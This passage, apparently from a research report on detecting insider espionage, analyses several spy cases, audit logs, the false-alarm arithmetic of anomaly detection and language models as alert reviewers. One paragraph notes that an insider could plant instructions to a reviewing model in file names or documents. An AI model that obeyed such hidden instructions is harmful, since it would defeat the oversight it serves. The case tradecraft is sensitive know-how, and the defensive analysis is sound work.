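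Schultz's searches also closely followed his handler's requests. On August 22, 2022, the handler asked about the THAAD missile defense system, and the next day Schultz downloaded ten documents, some about THAAD. Anyone who could see both the messages and the downloads would have understood what was happening, but a security officer with only the download log would have seen an intelligence analyst reading about weapons.

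The documents Schultz sent were restricted but unclassified, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Army Intelligence Analyst Pleads Guilty to Charges of Conspiracy to Obtain*. The 2012 standards require monitoring on classified networks. The indictment does not name the networks he used, but if they were unclassified, the Army could have met those standards without monitoring his downloads. Data-loss prevention software could have caught at least one transfer, because Schultz emailed a document with restrictive markings from his Army account to his personal one. There is no public sign that anything flagged it.

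The government has not disclosed what first led investigators to Schultz, either in the indictment or in its announcements of his arrest, plea and sentence. The Justice Department's *U.S. Army Intelligence Analyst Arrested and Charged with Conspiracy to Obtain* credits the investigation to the FBI and the Army Counterintelligence Command but does not identify who alerted them. The exact dates and counts of his downloads could have come from government logs, his own devices or both. Even if they came from logs, investigators may have pulled those logs only after a tip.

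He could therefore have gone undetected for up to 21 months. The FBI may have been watching him for part of that time, as it watched Alexander Ma for years.

### How the two men were handled

| | Mallory | Schultz |
|---|---|---|
| Access | None since 2012; he sold older material | Current clearance and access to Army systems |
| Contact with handler | Online, then two trips to Shanghai and a special phone | Online; the indictment describes no meeting |
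| Documents sent | At least 2 of the 8 he scanned | At least 92 |
| Payment | $25,000 in cash | About $42,000 in 14 online payments |
| First contact to arrest | About 4 months | About 21 months |
| Trigger | Probably his former colleagues' reports | Not public |

Mallory's lack of access made him easier to catch. He needed help from people still working at the CIA, so he asked former colleagues, who reported him. Meeting Yang in Shanghai also meant taking cash and a phone through customs. Schultz, by contrast, could find documents at work and collect his pay without leaving home. His handler suggested meeting at a Formula 1 race overseas, but there is no record that they did.

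Schultz took a risk similar to Mallory's when, at his handler's urging, he tried to recruit a friend, another Army analyst, who worked for the command that covers China. In November 2022 the friend sent him a paper, which the handler dismissed as "too simple." The friend could have reported Schultz later, though nothing public suggests that this happened.

Two cases are too few to show that spies last longer when their handlers stay online, especially since Mallory was unusually careless and Schultz sold less closely guarded material. Still, a recruit who never meets the handler in person avoids the border checks and bundles of cash that made Mallory conspicuous, and an AI handler could never meet a recruit in person. Online contact does leave a trail of messages and payments, but like Teixeira's Discord records, that trail is more useful for proving a case than for starting one. Schultz's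 handler told him to destroy evidence and use encrypted apps, yet the indictment quotes their messages at length.

More recent cases have not made it much clearer what exposes these spies. Jinchao Wei, a Navy sailor arrested in August 2023, received 200 months in prison for espionage, according to Small Wars Journal's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China* (2026). *Army sergeant pleads guilty in plot to sell military secrets to China* (Seck, 2026) reported Sergeant Jian Zhao's guilty plea that November. It is hard to find a recent case in which the handler worked entirely online and the government has explained what exposed the recruit.

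Part of the reason is that most accused spies plead guilty. Kahn pointed out that intelligence agencies prefer to avoid trials, which can expose their sources and methods. Mallory's former colleagues testified at his trial, but because Schultz pleaded guilty, prosecutors never had to explain in open court how they had found him. An agency with effective monitoring might be especially keen to keep it secret. The known triggers are therefore a biased sample, and logs may have exposed more online recruits than the public record suggests.

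## Mariam Thompson and Abraham Lemma: spies found through network audits

The cases of Mariam Thompson and Abraham Lemma are the best public evidence that logs can expose a covert spy. Neither published anything, so no news story alerted the government. Thompson, a linguist for the American military in Iraq, began opening files on secret informants at the end of December 2019, and the FBI arrested her within 60 days. The government has described the logs in her case in detail but has not said whether they started the investigation. Lemma, a computer technician at the State Department, passed secrets to Ethiopia for well over a year before the department found him, which it credits to a review of activity on its classified networks.

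### Fifty-seven files in six weeks

Thompson had worked as a contract linguist since 2006 and held a Top Secret clearance. In mid-December 2019 she returned to a special operations base in Erbil, in northern Iraq, where she translated for Americans who worked with human sources, people who secretly supply information. She was also in an online romance with a Lebanese man she had never met in person but planned to marry. They spoke by video several times a day.

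According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia's *United States' Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* (2021), he did not ask Thompson for secrets until an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani on January 3, 2020. He then asked which sources had helped target Soleimani. Thompson understood that the request came from Hizballah, the Lebanese armed group.

Danielle Ray, the FBI agent on the case, described the log evidence in *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* (2020). From about December 30, Thompson's activity on the military's Secret-level systems changed markedly. By February 10 she had opened about 57 files on eight sources, including their names and photographs, without any legitimate need to see them. Her activity was suspicious because of whose files she opened. She opened only about nine a week, so a limit on volume, which could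 have caught Chelsea Manning, would have missed her.

Thompson tried to leave few traces. At first she memorized details or put them on sticky notes, then wrote them out in her room and showed the pages to the Lebanese man on video calls. Later she pasted extracts from several files into a Word document, photographed the screen with a forbidden phone and closed the document without saving it. These methods hid the copying, but the log recorded that she had opened the files.

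Thompson's logged activity changed four days before Soleimani's death, so she may have started spying earlier than she admitted. But the change also came the day after American airstrikes on an Iranian-backed militia, when many people on the base probably had good reasons to read unfamiliar files.

On February 19, FBI agents searched her locked room and found a handwritten Arabic note under the mattress that named three sources. A court had authorized the search, so investigators already suspected her, and she had gone undetected for at most about seven weeks. They arrested her on February 27. She had passed on information about at least eight sources and 20 targets of American operations, so even this quick detection came too late to prevent their exposure.

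Thompson pleaded guilty in March 2021. Her lawyer, David Benowitz, stressed in *Defendant's Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* (2021) that her crimes had lasted less than 60 days, and Thompson told the judge that she had stopped once she realized the man was lying to her. Prosecutors doubted this because she and the man had exchanged more than 60 messages and calls on the day before her arrest. They asked for 30 years, and the Justice Department announced a sentence of 23 years.

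### Whether the logs came first

Prosecutors wrote only that the Defense Department and the FBI "determined" in February 2020 that Thompson was passing secrets. Ray did not explain how the investigation began, and she said she had left out some of what she knew.

Some details suggest that the case began with the logs. Ray's first affidavit relied on them and on the note from Thompson's room, and it accused her only of keeping secrets without permission. The published proof that she had passed anything on came from the Lebanese man's internet account. Ray's second affidavit, in March, said that a service provider had given the FBI a screenshot from that account on about February 26. It showed Thompson holding up a note during a video call. If the case had started with a tip from inside Hizballah, the FBI would have had some reason to allege from the beginning that she had passed secrets on,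 although it might have kept such a tip out of court.

A tip is still quite possible. The United States has good reason to watch Hizballah closely, and it could have intercepted the Lebanese man's messages or heard that the group had learned informants' names. Investigators could then have searched the logs for anyone who had opened the exposed sources' files, much as they searched for Asif Rahman's two documents.

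In the transcript of Thompson's interrogation, which prosecutors attached to their memorandum, one of her two questioners mentioned getting to know her in "the past couple weeks." This suggests that she was under suspicion by mid-February, within days of the last file access that Ray listed. Someone may have noticed her reading the files almost immediately, but a tip at that time would explain the quick suspicion equally well.

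The logs could plausibly have triggered the investigation, but the published papers don't establish that they did. If a tip came first, Thompson's case resembles those of Rahman and Reality Winner, whom logs helped to identify after something else had revealed the loss.

### Lemma and the 60-day review

Lemma's case is clearer. A State Department spokesperson said the department found him during a 60-day review of its classified networks, according to CBS News' *State Dept IT contractor charged with espionage*. It had started the review on its own initiative after the Teixeira leak.

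Lemma worked evenings on the help desk of the State Department's intelligence bureau and, from about May 2022, had a day job at the Justice Department. An unnamed FBI agent set out the evidence in *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Criminal Complaint and Arrest Warrant* (2023). Lemma was allowed to open other agencies' intelligence sites only if a State Department employee had submitted a help request that required it. He opened them without such requests, mostly to read about Ethiopia, where he had family.

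| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By December 18, 2021 | Lemma is sending information to an Ethiopian contact |
| July 2022 | Earliest month given for his unauthorized searches of other agencies' sites |
| August 2022 | He sends an Ethiopian intelligence official Top Secret satellite imagery |
| December 19, 2022, to August 7, 2023 | He copies text from at least 85 intelligence reports and opens at least 48 more |
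| About April to June 2023 | The State Department reviews its networks |
| August 2, 2023 | First dated observation of him at work by investigators |
| August 24, 2023 | The FBI arrests him |

Lemma was authorized to move material between classified systems, which gave him an excuse for burning discs. He pasted extracts into Word documents, deleted the classification markings and burned the files onto discs, at least two of which had the green labels the department uses for unclassified material. He also carried handwritten notes out in his pocket.

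The December 2021 messages appear in allAfrica's *Ethiopian-American Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia, Faces Up to 22 Years* (2026). From then, Lemma went undetected for at least 16 to 18 months, depending on when during the review somebody spotted him. It could have been several months longer, because prosecutors date the conspiracy to 2021 without naming a month.

After that, the government knew about him for roughly two to four months before the arrest. The "more than two years" in the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026) therefore includes time when he was already under suspicion. Watching him provided strong evidence but also let him keep downloading files. On August 18, while investigators watched, he made about ten downloads, most of them Secret or Top Secret, and left the building with a disc in his pocket.

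Lemma flew to Ethiopia on about April 12, 2023, and was back at work by June 16, so he was away for most of the review. The reviewers probably found him in old records, some of which had been available for most of a year. The spokesperson's account is the only public evidence of what led to his detection, and the department had an interest in presenting the arrest as its own success. But the FBI agent relied heavily on State Department records of what Lemma had opened, printed and burned to disc, which fits that account.

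The review worked, but the department carried it out only after an airman at another agency had embarrassed the government. If the department had held such a review every year, and each one caught everyone like Lemma, a spy who started on a random date would have operated for six months on average before the next review began. Monthly reviews would cut that to about two weeks.

Lemma pleaded guilty on November 3, 2026, to conspiring to transmit defense secrets to a foreign government. He agreed to a prison term of 120 to 262 months, and the judge is due to sentence him in April 2027. An FBI official said Lemma had admitted that Ethiopian officials used his information in military operations, according to the Associated Press' *US contractor admits passing top-secret information to Ethiopia in its war* (2026).

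### How software picks out unusual behavior

People can read old records by hand in a one-off review. A continuous check of a large network needs software to choose which records they should read, and a common method is anomaly detection. It has three steps:

1. **Baseline:** The software learns what is normal for a user, such as how many files they open in a week and on which subjects.
2. **Deviation score:** It measures how far the user's latest behavior is from that baseline.
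3. **Review:** If the score passes a threshold, an analyst checks whether there is an innocent explanation.

Suppose a linguist opens an average of four source files a week, with a standard deviation (a measure of weekly variation) of two. If she opens nine files one week, her score is (9 − 4) / 2, or 2.5. If her weekly totals follow a bell curve, she would score at least that high in about 0.6% of weeks through ordinary variation. On a network with 100,000 similar users, an alert threshold of 2.5 would produce about 620 false alerts a week.

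The baseline can also be unreliable. Thompson's behavior changed only about two weeks after she returned to Erbil, so the software would have had little recent history to compare it with. If a user spies from the first day on the job, the spying becomes part of the baseline. If Lemma had read reports on Ethiopia every week since he was hired, another week of it would have looked normal for him.

Comparing users with colleagues in the same job helps with both problems. If the crisis explained the change in Thompson's reading after the airstrikes, other linguists in Erbil would have changed theirs too. Few help-desk technicians other than Lemma would have been reading about Ethiopia.

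Even then, a high score is only a reason to investigate, and checking whether the person's job required the activity matters as much as the score. Someone had to know what Thompson's work involved to conclude that she had no need for the 57 files. In Lemma's case, the State Department confirmed that nobody had asked him to copy the reports, strip their markings or put them on discs.

### A thousand false alarms for one spy

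Spies are so rare that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. For example, if a network has 100,000 users and one is a spy, a detector that flags 90% of spies and 1% of innocent users would flag about 1,000 innocent people.

- The expected number of spies flagged is 0.9.
- The expected number of innocent users flagged is 1% of 99,999, or about 1,000.
- The chance that any particular flagged user is the spy is therefore 0.9 / 1,000.9, or about 1 in 1,100.

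If each alert takes an hour to check, the 1,000 alerts from one run of the detector would take one analyst about half a year. If the detector produced another 1,000 alerts every month, the agency would need six full-time analysts to find, at best, one spy. They would also spend nearly all their time clearing innocent people, which could make them too quick to accept an excuse from the real spy.

An agency can improve these odds by letting fewer people open each file. Someone who cannot open a file cannot steal it directly or trigger a false alarm by reading it. The agency can also raise an alert only when two different signals appear together, such as unusual reading and unusual copying to discs. The table assumes that only 2,000 users need the sensitive files, that the spy is one of them, and that the second signal is as accurate as the first.

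| Method | Innocent users flagged | Chance of flagging the spy | Chance that an alert is the spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, 100,000 users | 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 1,100 |
| One signal, 2,000 users | 20 | 90% | 1 in 23 |
| Two signals, 100,000 users | 10 | 81% | 1 in 13 |
| Two signals, 2,000 users | 0.2 | 81% | 4 in 5 |

The last two rows are optimistic because they treat the signals as independent. An analyst who moves to a new subject will read unfamiliar files and may also copy more of them. If a fifth of the innocent users who trigger the first signal also trigger the second, the third row has 200 false alarms instead of 10, and the chance that an alert points to the spy falls to about 1 in 250. Requiring two signals also misses more spies than requiring one.

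Lemma left many signals that could have been combined. He burned data to discs, removed classification markings and made two long trips to the country he was reading about. He also deposited more than $55,000 in one bank account between January 2022 and July 2023, though some of that came from checks, and his employer would not normally have seen his bank records.

The State Department might have done even better with a simple rule that automatically compared visits to other agencies' sites with help-desk requests. Lemma's visits would have stood out without any baseline. Some technicians would have forgotten to record a request, but an analyst could have cleared them with one phone call.

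The 90% and 1% figures are invented, and nobody outside the agencies knows what real detectors achieve. Researchers have tried such tools on real workforces, and Erola and colleagues (2022), for example, deployed a tool at three multinational organizations. In a trial like this, researchers can count the alerts that analysts dismiss, but they cannot reliably measure the share of malicious insiders caught, because nobody knows how many the organization has. An agency could have staff imitate spies and count how many the software flags, although the imitators may not behave like real spies.

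### Language models as log reviewers

Analysts' time is the main limit in these calculations, and language models could save some of it. A model could read each alert alongside the user's job description, help-desk requests and travel records, then pass to a person only the alerts those records don't explain. This is closer to what the State Department did by hand than to calculating a deviation score.

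Suppose a model correctly dismisses 95% of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 10% of real spies. The 1,000 false alarms fall to 50, the chance of catching the spy drops from 90% to 81%, and about 1 in 63 of the remaining alerts points to the spy. Because the model would do the first reading of alerts, the agency could also use a more sensitive detector. If the detector flagged 99% of spies and 5% of innocent users, the model would leave 250 false alarms, a quarter of the original number, and an 89% chance of catching the spy.

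It is much less certain whether models can do this on a classified network. Researchers often test insider detection on synthetic logs, because employers rarely share real ones and confirmed spies are scarce. A model that finds the insider in synthetic logs may do worse on a real network, where many of the explanations for people's activity were never written down. If a supervisor asks a technician in person to look at a report, the request leaves no record, and the model may raise a false alarm.

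An insider can also write some of the text the model is given. A help-desk technician like Lemma might file a fake request to justify each search, and an insider could hide instructions to the model in a file name or document. Fake requests could fool a human analyst too, but an analyst can phone the supposed sender. No agency seems to have publicly credited a language model with catching a spy.

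### Spies who stay within their duties

Thompson and Lemma both read files that their jobs did not require, so their cases may be a poor guide to spies who read only what their jobs require. Logs are most likely to expose people who stray outside their duties, so such people will make up most of any list of spies caught through logs, however many others go unnoticed.

Lemma was especially easy to detect once somebody looked, because he was not the bureau's Ethiopia analyst. For someone in that job, the 133 reports he copied or opened in under eight months would have been a small number to read. Burning discs might still have exposed him, but if he had taken notes by hand, the log would have shown nothing unusual.

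Thompson's case is a harder test, because her work required her to use the same systems and open some of the files. Even so, the evidence against her was that she opened files she did not need. If she had passed on only what she learned while translating, the logs would have looked normal. She might have exposed fewer sources, but the government would have needed a tip, an intercepted message or a mistake to catch her.

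Like an alert for bulk copying, comparing what employees read with what their duties require can reduce the loss of secrets without catching anyone, because an insider who knows about the check has to stick to material the job already provides. A help-desk technician's job provides very little, but an officer who manages sources could still take the names that a foreign intelligence service most wants.

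## Jonathan Toebbe and Nathan Laatsch: arrests made by FBI sting

Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer, and Nathan Laatsch, who worked in the insider threat division of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), each offered secrets to a friendly foreign government and ended up delivering them to the FBI. The FBI arrested Laatsch less than three months after his offer and Toebbe about 18 months after his. Nothing public suggests that an audit log exposed either man, though both arrests look quick next to Robert Hanssen's. The FBI got Toebbe's offer after it reached the country he had written to, and probably learned of Laatsch's in a similar way. By his own account, Toebbe had carried documents out of work for several years before anyone noticed.

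### How the FBI takes the buyer's place

A sting of this kind depends on an insider who is looking for a buyer. It usually runs like this:

1. The insider writes to a foreign government and offers secrets, sometimes with a sample.
2. The offer reaches the FBI. The foreign government may hand it over, or the FBI may have an informant there.
3. An FBI agent replies, posing as the buyer, and asks for documents.
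4. The insider delivers them to a place that the FBI is watching.
5. The FBI makes the arrest once it has enough evidence, often after more than one delivery.

The FBI waits for a delivery because an offer alone is weak evidence of what the sender would do, and an anonymous offer may not reveal who sent it. Once an agent is posing as the buyer, the FBI can decide how many deliveries to collect. The time from offer to arrest therefore mostly reflects how cautious the insider is and how long the FBI lets the case run. The date the offer reached the FBI is the useful one for judging detection.

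### Toebbe's envelope

On April 1, 2020, Toebbe mailed a brown envelope to a foreign government, which a former CIA officer writing for ClearanceJobs identified as Brazil. It held Navy documents, a letter asking the recipient to forward it to military intelligence, and a memory card with instructions for replying secretly. FBI agent Van Tromp's *Criminal Complaint* (2021) states that the FBI's attaché in that country obtained the package on about December 20, nearly nine months later. Stars and Stripes' *Navy nuclear engineer and his wife charged* (2021) notes that the court papers do not explain how the FBI got it. The country's officials may have kept it for months before telling the Americans.

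Six days later, an agent calling himself "Bob" emailed the sender, who was using the name "Alice." Toebbe took more than six weeks to answer. He refused to meet anyone and worried that an adversary had intercepted his letter, so he asked the buyers to prove who they were by displaying a signal on their building in Washington over Memorial Day weekend. An impostor would normally have no access to the building, but the FBI placed a signal at a site associated with the country, presumably with its permission. Toebbe wrote back that he was now comfortable.

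On June 26, 2021, FBI agents watched Toebbe leave a memory card hidden in half a peanut butter sandwich near a trail in West Virginia, while his wife, Diana, apparently kept lookout. He made two more deliveries, in July and August. In July he wrote that American investigators might risk $10,000 or $20,000 as bait but would never hand over $100,000. The FBI had paid him $30,000 by then, and its next payment of $70,000 brought the total to $100,000.

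The FBI arrested the couple on October 9, 2021, and both later pleaded guilty. The arrests came 556 days after Toebbe mailed the package. It took 263 days to reach the FBI, which spent the other 293 days running the sting, including 105 days after agents saw Toebbe make his first delivery.

### What the Navy missed

Toebbe must have taken the documents before he could offer them, so counting from April 2020 understates how long he went undetected. He wrote in one letter that he had collected them over several years in the normal course of his job and smuggled them past security checkpoints a few pages at a time. He had worked on naval reactors since October 2012, so he went undetected for several years, and at most about eight. This estimate depends on his own word, and he had a reason to sound careful to a buyer, but Van Tromp mentions no suspicion of him before the package turned up.

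The inventory Toebbe sent the FBI adds up to a little over 5,000 sheets of paper. If he took them at an even rate, he removed about seven sheets per working day over three years, or about three per working day over seven and a half years. An alert designed to catch someone like Chelsea Manning would have missed him. His descriptions suggest that he printed the files at work, with four pages to a sheet and large drawings split across several sheets, so a print log might have recorded much of the theft. But an engineer who printed seven sheets a day to do his job would have produced a similar log.

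The other checks did not catch Toebbe either. The government renewed his Top Secret clearance on March 25, 2020, a week before he mailed the envelope. He had also taken the training that teaches employees the warning signs of an insider threat, and he used it to avoid them, writing, "We made very sure not to display even a single one."

Once the FBI had the package, investigators knew which documents to look up in the Navy's logs, as they did when Asif Rahman's two documents appeared online. Van Tromp does not describe such a search, and first connects Toebbe to the case through the delivery in West Virginia, six months after the FBI obtained the package. The affidavit leaves out some of what the FBI knew, so investigators may have had Toebbe's name earlier. If they searched the logs and didn't find him, too many engineers may have used the same manuals, or he may have printed his copies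 too long ago.

### Laatsch's offer to sell the monitoring

Laatsch joined the DIA in 2019 and worked on the tools it uses to catch insiders. In March 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government, offering intelligence reports. Law&Crime's *Intelligence worker unhappy with Trump admin tried to share classified info* reports that he also offered "intimate knowledge of how DIA tracks and monitors user activity." He wrote that he did not share the Trump administration's values.

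To prove that he was genuine, Laatsch attached photographs of two government identification cards with his name and face blacked out, but he left other details visible on one of them. ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* quotes court records in which the government says these details led investigators to him. They had identified him before the undercover agent started writing to him.

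The FBI acted on a tip it received the same month. The Justice Department's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information* does not identify the source, but ClearanceJobs reported that the foreign government had contacted the United States. According to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*, news reports name the country as Germany.

Video cameras recorded Laatsch copying documents by hand at his desk. Nextgov's *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info* (2025) dates the start of the copying to April 28, while ALXnow dates the earliest footage to April 15. Both dates are after the tip. He hid the pages in his socks and lunchbox, then typed them up before delivery. In a note to his supposed buyer, he complained that many of the documents had taken 40 to 60 minutes each. At that rate, the nine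 documents he left on a thumb drive in an Arlington park on May 1 would have taken six to nine hours to copy.

A week later Laatsch asked for citizenship in return. The agent then told him which subjects to concentrate on, and he spent much of the second half of May copying more material. On May 29 he used a laptop in a park to transfer more than 20 documents to the FBI, and agents arrested him.

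Laatsch pleaded guilty on August 26, 2026, to transmitting national defense information, and the judge is due to sentence him on January 27, 2027. The maximum is life in prison, but under the plea agreement he will recommend at least 11 years and prosecutors will recommend no more than 18. *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case* (Belmore, 2026) reports that no foreign government received the documents because the FBI controlled both deliveries.

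| | Toebbe | Laatsch |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | April 1, 2020 | March 2025 |
| Offer reaches the FBI | About December 20, 2020 | March 2025 |
| Identification | By June 26, 2021 | Before the undercover agent first wrote to him |
| First delivery to the FBI | June 26, 2021 | May 1, 2025 |
| Arrest | October 9, 2021 | May 29, 2025 |
| Undetected period | Nearly 9 months from the offer, but several years from the first documents taken | Under a month from the offer |

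The ClearanceJobs article argues that both men hid what they were doing until friendly governments reported them. That is fair for Toebbe but too harsh on the DIA in Laatsch's case, because all of his documented copying came after the FBI had his email. As far as is publicly known, he had done nothing at work before then that the agency's software could have detected.

On May 10, Laatsch assured the agent that the DIA could not easily open a case on him, because it would have to change his permissions and he would notice. The FBI had by then been investigating him for about two months, so his case also does not show that an expert in monitoring can evade it.

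### What interceptions do to the long-run trend

A database that recorded only the time from offer to arrest would list Laatsch as one of the fastest catches ever. If it included enough such cases from after agencies installed monitoring software, the software would appear to have sped up detection, even though a foreign official had detected each case.

Herbig's figures on people whom the authorities intercepted before they could pass anything give a rough idea of the size of this problem, but they do not separate stings from other causes of interception. The FBI seems to have relied on stings more over time. At least ten people in the newest group, and nobody in the two earlier groups, handed over information in hotel rooms, where the FBI had learned to record such meetings.

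The fairer comparison leaves the interceptions out and looks only at spies who passed something.

| | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted before passing anything | 6 of 68 (9%) | 29 of 74 (39%) | 19 of 67 (28%) |
| Of the others, spied for less than a year | 14 of 62 (23%) | 10 of 45 (22%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |
| Of the others, spied for 5 years or more | 25 of 62 (40%) | 19 of 45 (42%) | 12 of 48 (25%) |

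Without the interceptions, the apparent improvement between the first two groups disappears. The later drop is also bigger than in the full figures, where the decline in interceptions after 1990 partly offset it.

Interceptions still account for between about a quarter and two-fifths of the overall fall in long careers. The share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37% in the earliest group to 18% in the newest. If the authorities had intercepted only 9% of the newest group, and the rest had lasted as long as its other spies did, the share would have been 23%. On that calculation, shorter careers account for 14 points of the fall and interceptions for 5. Changing the interception rate first and the career lengths second gives 11 points for shorter careers and 8 for interceptions.

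The remaining difference does appear in the data, but it is uncertain. With groups this small, a gap as wide as 40% versus 25% would appear by chance about one time in ten. Right truncation, which leaves recent long careers out of the data, could also explain much of the gap.

Herbig's list of how the authorities detected these spies also offers little support for crediting logs. For the newest group, it contains 107 mentions of a method, including 38 of surveillance, 24 of tips and 8 of an offer for sale. Computer logs have no category of their own. They may be among the 18 mentions of "other," but that category was 17% of the total, down from 23% in the earliest group. Some computer monitoring might also be counted as surveillance. The list is a poor guide to what triggered an investigation, because one spy can appear under several headings. Toebbe, for example, could have counted as an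 offer for sale, a tip and surveillance.

### What a sting can prevent

Stings are valuable, even if they should not count as evidence for logging. Detecting a thief quickly limits the damage, but a sting that starts early enough can prevent it. Everything Laatsch is known to have delivered went to the FBI. Toebbe's sting began too late to keep his material from the foreign government, which had already held his sample for months. A Navy expert found that the sample contained restricted reactor data. But the sting gave the FBI a chance to stop Toebbe before he found a real buyer for the full collection, which he hoped to sell for $5 million.

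Fear of a sting can also hinder spies the FBI never hears about. Toebbe spent months arguing over meeting places and payments because he feared his buyer was an FBI agent. A real foreign intelligence officer would have faced the same suspicion, and some would-be spies may give up at that stage, though nobody can count how many.

Logs can help once the FBI has learned of a suspect some other way. Investigators could easily compare Laatsch's handwritten copies with the DIA's record of the documents he opened. They could also use that record to check whether he had been reading similar material before March 2025, perhaps for an earlier buyer. Public accounts of his case focus much more on the video of him writing at his desk than on any log. Van Tromp relied on employment records and a Navy expert to show that Toebbe had been able to get the documents.

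### Spies who already have a handler

Stings work best against volunteers, who made up 60% of the 67 people in Herbig's newest group. The other 40% were recruits. Foreign intelligence services recruited 60% of those, or about 16 people, and family or friends recruited the rest. Recruits don't need to send an offer that someone could forward to the FBI. Korbein Schultz, for example, never had to look for a buyer because his handler found him online.

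The FBI can still pose as a recruit's handler or the handler's colleague, as it did with Manuel Rocha and Alexander Ma. But it already suspected both men and used the undercover agents to get them talking. If an agent approached employees at random, posing as their Russian handler, this would mostly alarm innocent people, and a real spy would probably report the approach to Moscow.

Even volunteers are safe from this kind of sting if they approach a government that will buy their secrets rather than report them. Toebbe and Laatsch both wrote to countries on good terms with the United States, and those countries had more to gain from reporting the offers than from accepting them. Hanssen wrote to the KGB, which bought his information, and the FBI took about fifteen years to identify him.

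## Ana Montes and the engineers who photographed screens: theft that leaves no copying record

Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), spied for Cuba for more than 16 years, largely by memorizing what she read at work. Nathan Laatsch later copied documents by hand at the same agency. In a pending California case, prosecutors allege that a couple photographed a work screen with a phone after Google had caught one of them uploading files. None of these methods copies a file on the work system, so a log can show only that someone opened the document. Opening it raises suspicion if the person had no reason to do so, but Montes took care to open only what her job could explain.

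### A spy who kept to her own subject

In 1984 Montes was working at the Justice Department and studying at Johns Hopkins University, where a fellow student introduced her to a Cuban intelligence officer. She opposed American policy in Nicaragua and spied out of conviction. She secretly visited Cuba in March 1985 and joined the DIA that September. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) is the fullest official account of her methods, although censors blacked out much of it before release.

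Montes decided early on never to carry classified documents out of the building, and the guards' random bag inspections strengthened her resolve. She met her Cuban handlers every two or three weeks, usually at restaurants around Washington, and passed on what she remembered in conversation or in written notes. One exception was her own security file, which the DIA released to her after she made a Privacy Act request in 1992. She photographed the reports for the Cubans.

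She also believed that the DIA could trace what employees did on its computers, so she searched only for subjects within her area of work and told the Cubans that she would not go after anything else. The public can't tell whether she was right, because censors removed most of the paragraph that begins "In actual fact, the DIA." Either way, her belief limited her searches, much as Robert Hanssen said monitoring would have changed his.

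This restriction hampered the Cubans less than one might expect. Montes started out covering Central America, looked for a way to work on Cuba instead, and got the Cuba post in February 1993. Colleagues came to regard her as the Defense Department's leading expert on the country, and she gained access to several tightly restricted programs. A log of her reading would have looked normal for a Cuba analyst. Even if monitoring confines spies to material their jobs require, they can still apply for jobs with more useful access, and the application will look like ordinary ambition.

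### A colleague's suspicion and a later lead

| Date | Event | Time since her first trip to Cuba |
|---|---|---|
| April 1996 | A coworker reports her | 11 years |
| By April 1998 | The FBI and other agencies are looking for an unidentified Cuban spy | About 13 years |
| September and October 2000 | DIA investigators focus on Montes and take their evidence to the FBI | About 15 and a half years |
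| September 21, 2001 | The FBI arrests her | 16 and a half years |

In February 1996, Cuba shot down aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group. The day before, Montes had arranged for American officials to meet representatives of a think tank that had sent retired officers to Cuba. Soon afterward, someone from the think tank said publicly that Washington shared the blame. Her coworker thought that Cuban intelligence had planned this sequence of events and that Montes was involved. He had also heard secondhand that she took a phone call during the crisis, became agitated and left the Pentagon two hours early.

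A DIA agent interviewed Montes that November, seven months after the report. She gave satisfactory answers, other witnesses supported her account, and the agent could not substantiate the allegations. The DIA finished renewing her clearance by the following March. The coworker was right about Montes, but he had little evidence, and an audit of her computer use would probably have helped her because everything she had opened would have been relevant to her job.

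The undetected period probably ended with the hunt for the unidentified spy, which was under way by April 1998. Investigators had partial information about a trip the spy had made to the American naval base at Guantanamo Bay. They looked for flight records, but the military's airlift command routinely destroyed these after six months. Investigators also judged early on that the spy worked at the CIA, the same mistake the FBI was making about Hanssen. An FBI supervisor later said the Defense Department had been on the list of agencies to check, but agents had not reached it yet.

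The published review does not explain how DIA investigators matched the profile to Montes; the relevant section, titled "Serendipity," is almost entirely blacked out. The Miami Herald's *Book reveals Pentagon searched for second Cuban spy* describes Chris Simmons, a former counterintelligence officer, as a central figure in identifying her. One Defense Department official told the department's Office of Inspector General that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky."

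When FBI agents confronted Montes, they told her that a senior Cuban intelligence official had supplied information implicating her. They may have been bluffing, but a foreign source would fit the pattern of other long spying careers. Computer records could also have contributed, since censors cut a section about the DIA's file system for analysts from the account of the hunt. The case is therefore good evidence that logs raised no alarm for about 13 years, but it leaves unclear whether they helped to identify her afterward.

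The FBI wanted to keep watching Montes in case she led it to other Cuban agents. After the September 11 attacks, the DIA's director pressed for an arrest before the bombing of Afghanistan began. Montes pleaded guilty in March 2002, and a judge sentenced her to 25 years in prison.

### What the log can still show

If Reality Winner had memorized her report instead of printing it, investigators would have had to start with everyone who had opened it. They can shorten such a list if they know of several stolen reports, as they did with Asif Rahman's two documents. That works poorly for a specialist like Montes, because colleagues on the same subject tend to read the same reports. If 20 analysts read every report on Cuba, all 20 stay on the list no matter how many stolen reports investigators learn about. Investigators would need some other fact to tell the analysts apart, such as a trip to Guantanamo.

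Methods that leave no copying record give much less protection to someone who opens files outside their duties, as Mariam Thompson did, because opening those files is itself suspicious.

### Google's alert and the photographs that followed

The California case may show what happens when an employer's software does catch someone, though prosecutors have yet to prove the allegations. A grand jury indicted three engineers on February 18, 2026, and the authorities arrested them the next day. Samaneh Ghandali had worked at Google on security for its phone processors, and her sister, Soroor Ghandali, had been an intern there. Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, worked for a firm the indictment calls Company 2, which made Snapdragon processors. Courthouse News' *Silicon Valley engineer pleads not guilty to stealing trade secrets* identifies Snapdragon as a Qualcomm brand.

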